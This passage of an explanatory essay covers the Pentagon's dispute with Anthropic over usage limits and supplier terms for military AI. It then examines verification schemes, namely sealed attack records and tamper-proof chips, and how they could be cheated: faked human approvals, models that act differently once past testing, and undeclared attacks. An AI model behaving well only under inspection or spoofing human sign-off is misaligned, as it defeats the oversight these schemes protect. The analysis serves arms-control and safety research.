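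The Pentagon feared something similar from Anthropic. Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. An officer who fears a breach of contract may hesitate even if the software would allow the action. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

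"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, however. In a classified programme, the department's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and a court may never learn of the use. No US statute imposes a general ban on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Congress is also part of the elected government, and a limit it passed would have more democratic legitimacy than either Anthropic's contract or Hegseth's memo, but it had not yet enacted one.

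### A limit on the product

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product better than its customer does. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department runs operations. Similarly, a crane maker can certify a crane for ten tonnes and refuse to certify it for fifteen without having a veto over what the builder constructs.

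The comparison works well for autonomous weapons. Anthropic said Claude could not yet choose and attack targets reliably enough, which is an engineering claim that the Pentagon could test. Such a limit should expire when a later model passes the tests. The comparison is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that AI allows a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. This may well be true, but an AI company has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

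A company doesn't need special expertise to decline a sale, though. The Pentagon had signed contracts containing both prohibitions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that a customer who distrusts a model can choose not to buy it.

That remedy would have left a gap, because contractors had built Claude into products that the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon could have told them to keep Claude out of weapons and targeting systems while allowing it for ordinary office work. The majority held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining each contractor's uses. Speed is a fair reason for a temporary ban but a weaker one for an indefinite ban. In the same months, several agencies were discussing with Anthropic how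 to use its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Defensive work on computer networks differs from combat, but an agency that feared sabotage would be unlikely to start with its network defenses.

### What other suppliers signed

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added in early March that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

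The weapons clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules, since it applies only where another rule requires human control. Citing the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 may help, since OpenAI takes this to mean that the department would still be bound by that version if the directive were rewritten. The surveillance clause comes closer to what Anthropic wanted, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for data that an agency collects about Americans while looking for someone else.

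OpenAI kept more technical control in exchange. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, choose their safety filters itself and have security-cleared employees involved. Cloud-only use also keeps the models off devices like the example drone. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad.

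Other suppliers have published less. The press reported in February that Musk's company xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. April reports described a Google contract under which the company's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its filters at the government's request.

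The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's filters, which could block a request during an operation, after excluding a company whose disputed limits could not block any requests. If the majority's definition of "deny" were applied to both companies, OpenAI would be the greater supply chain risk. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who formally has the final say than about who could interrupt the software.

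### A safeguard that looks like sabotage

The same conflict could arise over the border agency's smuggler-spotting model. If a US agency passed the model to the army and the supplier's key server did not issue a key to the armed drones, the supplier would have enforced its contract as the advocates of encryption intended. But a private company would also have switched off the army's drones, and on the majority's reading it would have manipulated a product to deny its function.

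Every supplier safeguard against misuse by a licensed customer carries some of this risk, because it works by preventing the customer from doing something. An army that cannot remove a confirmation step cannot use the weapon autonomously, and one that cannot remove a time limit cannot fly it for longer. The more effectively the supplier can enforce such limits, the more reason a military customer has to fear them. Nobody objects when the army requests the same features itself, because it can also remove them.

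Suppliers can reduce that fear by disclosing every limit before the sale, fixing it at delivery, and making the system refuse openly. A drone that displays "target type not permitted" and returns control to its pilot is much less alarming than one that quietly misses. But a limit fixed at delivery covers only the misuse the supplier foresaw. If the supplier later learns that a customer is bombing clinics, it can do nothing about the drones already sold.

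Anthropic's two prohibitions were public and did not change the software, but the company still received the label because of them. Careful design will therefore not protect a supplier while the September ruling stands. Congress could protect suppliers by adding "an adversary", a phrase it used in 2010, to the 2018 law, or by exempting any limit that a supplier disclosed before the government signed the contract.

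## Can outsiders check a military's AI without learning its secrets?

Even if Congress protected suppliers that disclose their limits, someone would still have to check whether the army obeyed those limits. The safeguards conflict here, because encrypting a model and running it on a closed network to keep out spies also prevents suppliers, auditors and other governments from learning how the army uses it.

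Checking a military's AI is easier within one country, because the government can give its own auditor a security clearance. An inspector from a rival country has to be convinced without seeing what the military wants to hide.

### What a supplier can see

How much a supplier can see depends mostly on who runs the servers. Anthropic can monitor its commercial service but not Claude Gov, which runs on systems that the Pentagon and its contractors control. According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also does not supervise the tests that each new version must pass.

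Google also agreed to supply AI for classified work that it cannot monitor. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google amended its Pentagon contract in April to include access through an API, the interface by which other programs send requests to a model. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the terms were more permissive than OpenAI's. The Next Web points out that on classified networks with no outside connection, Google cannot see the queries, the answers or the decisions that follow. Google employees had argued in a letter that the company could only be sure of avoiding harm by refusing classified work.

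OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its cloud-only arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers, which sort requests by risk. "Verify" is too strong, because a classifier can flag a request to plan an attack but cannot determine whether a list of trucks will go to a map-maker or a drone crew.

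| Where the model runs | Can the supplier see requests and answers? | Can it see what the customer does with them? | Can it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's commercial service | Usually, unless an enclave hides them | Only what the requests reveal | Yes |
| Classified cloud with the supplier's filters and cleared staff | The filters can, and perhaps the staff | Only what the staff learn | Yes |
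| Customer's closed network | No | No | No |
| Open weights on anyone's computer | No | No | No |
| The example drone | No | Only if the army hands over its logs | Only by refusing a key before take-off |

### Counting warheads from outside

Inspectors have checked secret weapons before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union wanted to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

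The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited a base of each type and measured the fast neutrons coming from the warheads, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings showed.

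A crude measurement was enough to tell one warhead from three. If one warhead gives 100 counts on the detector, three would give roughly 300, which is 200 percent above the benchmark and far outside the margin. A finer instrument might have revealed how the Soviets built their warheads. *Arms control treaty verification*, a conference paper from Argonne National Laboratory, describes the same balance for neutron images, which should show enough to verify a treaty without being needlessly intrusive.

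Physical inspection may not reveal how a military's AI behaves. Two copies of the example drone can have the same parts, weight and antenna, even though one waits for the pilot to lock onto a truck and the other picks its own target. A crew can switch a drone from one behaviour to the other with a single update. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

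A demonstration in front of inspectors would not prove how a military's AI will behave in the field. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem to malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment. Reading the code would not help for long either. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armies to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive, and notes that they could upload a different version once the inspectors had left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts, but around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

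A weapon's hardware can still show that no pilot could have approved its final target. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, for example, apparently had no antennas to receive a pilot's commands. Finding an antenna would not have shown that a pilot approved the targets.

### Sealed records on the example drone

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking attacks afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Their scheme assumes a treaty that requires a human decision for every attack and an international organisation that checks compliance. The military keeps its own records and gives the organisation only digital fingerprints of them.

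In the 2013 version, a recorder on the weapon stores evidence alongside one at the control station. The example drone blows itself up, so it needs a variant that Altmann outlined in 2024. An attack might go like this:

1. Before take-off, the pilot and the responsible commander each insert a physical key that identifies them. The control station does not work without the keys.
2. At 14:02:10 the pilot locks onto a truck 600 metres ahead of the drone. The station saves the commands, the video the pilot saw, and a second video of the pilot's hands on the controls. The record runs from just before the pilot selects the target until just after the order to attack.
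3. The drone immediately sends back its own data from before the attack.
4. The station computes a fingerprint of each record. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software anyone may examine, stores the fingerprints with the time.
5. Inspectors collect the fingerprints on regular visits, or the army sends them over a secure channel. The videos stay with the army.
6. Months later, villagers report that a drone chose its own target and hit a bus. The organisation asks for the record of 14:02:10, computes its fingerprint again and compares it with the old one.

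The delay protects the army because a video of a truck has little military value after several months. Altmann thinks the delay does not need to be much longer than a year.

He also calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That would be doubtful if every $400 drone had to carry a recorder that inspectors visited, but it is more plausible for the variant above, in which one ground station can serve hundreds of drones.

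Gubrud and Altmann claim that a thief who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish", but only the fingerprints would be unreadable. The times stored with them would show an enemy when each station attacked and how often. An army could hide this pattern by combining a day's fingerprints into one, but that would also hide it from inspectors.

### False records and missing ones

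A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a record since the attack, but the record may have been false from the start. An army could let software choose the targets and have a soldier press the button whenever the screen flashes. It could also leave the pilot's key in the station, let a program send the commands, and play an old video of somebody's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person sent a command.

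The organisation can detect some of this cheating from the recorded times. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that are too fast for people, and for swarms that split into more independent groups than the army has operators. If one station's list shows 40 attacks in ten minutes, an average of one every 15 seconds, the organisation has good reason to ask for the videos.

Jamming leaves a gap in the record, even if nobody tampers with it. If the link fails and the truck the pilot chose passes behind a barn, as in the earlier example, the drone may hit a different truck. The army would then have a genuine record of a human decision about a target that the drone did not hit. Inspectors could discover this only by comparing the video with the wreckage. The scheme suits drones connected by optical fibre much better, because they would keep sending pictures until impact.

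Unlisted attacks are a bigger problem than false records. A random sample can catch false records, just as it can catch missing chips. But the organisation could ask for every record on an army's list and still learn nothing about an attack the army left off.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. To check completeness for drone attacks, inspectors would have to start from craters, wrecks and witnesses' videos, then look for each attack in the stations' lists. When both sides use the same Chinese parts, inspectors may first have to establish whose drone it was.

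In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on routine inspections and national intelligence to find undeclared weapons. They think these would reveal any secret programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is reasonable for a new combat aircraft, which needs years of test flights, but too optimistic for the example drone, since Russia's Molniya began with volunteers in garages.

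Governments may also hesitate to use the powers a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but none has ever taken place.

### Chips that enforce an agreed rule

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want to build the inspector into the hardware. Ordinary attestation identifies the software on a chip. Their design, called flexHEG for short, would also report on what the chip computes and could block computations that break an agreed rule. It would work as follows:

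1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor.
2. The guarantee processor checks the work against the rules and signs statements about it. Chips can combine their statements to hide the details. If three chips have spent 2, 3 and 4 units of computation on a model, they can jointly certify that the total is below 10 without revealing the three numbers.
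3. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys, including the one that signs the statements. It can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip for good.
4. The rules can change through software updates. The power to approve them could lie with the chip's owner alone or with a group of states. A chip that misses an update, due perhaps every three months, stops working.

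In a data centre, a supplier could ease the conflict between secrecy and inspection by encrypting its model so that it runs only on approved chips and only with the agreed filter switched on. The defence ministry's questions would stay private, but the supplier would know that the filter had checked every one.

The supplier would still not know how the answers were used. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit. Their example is a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

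In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might use such chips to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop, but they call building enforcement into weapons "still quite speculative". On the example drone, the guarantee processor might withhold steering commands until it received the pilot's signed approval of the target. If approvals expired after 30 seconds, the processor would also need a dependable clock, one of the requirements in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

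The processor could confirm that an approval carried the pilot's signature, but not that a person had looked at the truck, because a program with access to the pilot's key could approve everything. A broader rule against military use would be even harder to enforce, because a chip cannot easily detect that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

An army could also remove the chip when a war started. Aarne and Petrie consider this one of the main open questions. The example drone is close to the worst case because its guidance computer is an add-on module, so a crew could swap the restricted one for an ordinary one. Making the computer hard to remove would mean redesigning the drone, and foreign inspectors would then want to see how the parts fit together, which the army may consider secret.

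The update rule would worry commanders even more. A drone that had spent four months in a depot without an update might be unable to fly. If a rival state had to approve each update, it could ground the whole fleet by withholding its signature.

### Hardware made by a rival

Two rivals would have to trust the same chip, which one of them or its ally probably made. Aarne and Petrie recall old suspicions that the US National Security Agency had weakened two American encryption standards. Their preferred remedy is for the two sides to design the enclosure together, with experts from each side having to justify every choice.

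If the rivals cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would be of little use, because the other would still block the forbidden computation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. But either side could also build in a fault that makes the outputs differ on command. A data centre operator might accept that risk, but an army at war would be letting its enemy lock its devices.

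Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart about one finished device in every 1,000. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, this sampling would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With ten tampered devices, the chance falls to 1 percent. The check is therefore much better at preventing a secret training programme, which needs many chips, than at preventing model theft, which may need only one compromised device.

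Undeclared chips pose the same problem here as unlisted attacks do for sealed records. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, but a state could still report some chips as lost and install them in a secret facility. The system would mostly not cover smaller chips, since Aarne and Petrie expect that it could exempt consumer graphics cards. The workshop that builds the example drone needs only one such card to retrain its model.

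### What exists so far

Neither proposal appears to have reached a real weapon by December 2026, although some of the parts for flexHEG exist. When Petrie and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, Nvidia's enclaves did not yet support work spread across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model inside enclaves on eight GPUs. Campaigners for the Chip Security Act also point to prototypes that report a chip's location.

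Such checks still lack an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state's laboratories. Researchers broke the security of the enclaves on current server chips with equipment that cost under $1,000. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their design was feasible, but they expected the physical security and the checking methods to take several years of work. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, recommends a publicly backed research programme to develop such technology.

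Researchers in this area have not prioritized weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement.

Sealed records need no new technology, since software for computing fingerprints is already widely used and armies routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. But in 2024 Altmann wrote that the method still needed development, testing, a systematic study of cheating, and rules for weapons that destroy themselves. The UN talks in November 2026 did not create an organisation that could hold the fingerprints. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them in the meantime, as a voluntary measure to build confidence.

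He names several nuclear verification projects as models for a trial. In one, the UK–Norway Initiative, British and Norwegian experts practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead and developed a detector that showed only whether an object had passed the test. Two allied armies could do something similar with a few hundred practice flights. One army would secretly let software choose the targets on ten flights, and the other would try to identify those ten from the sealed records.
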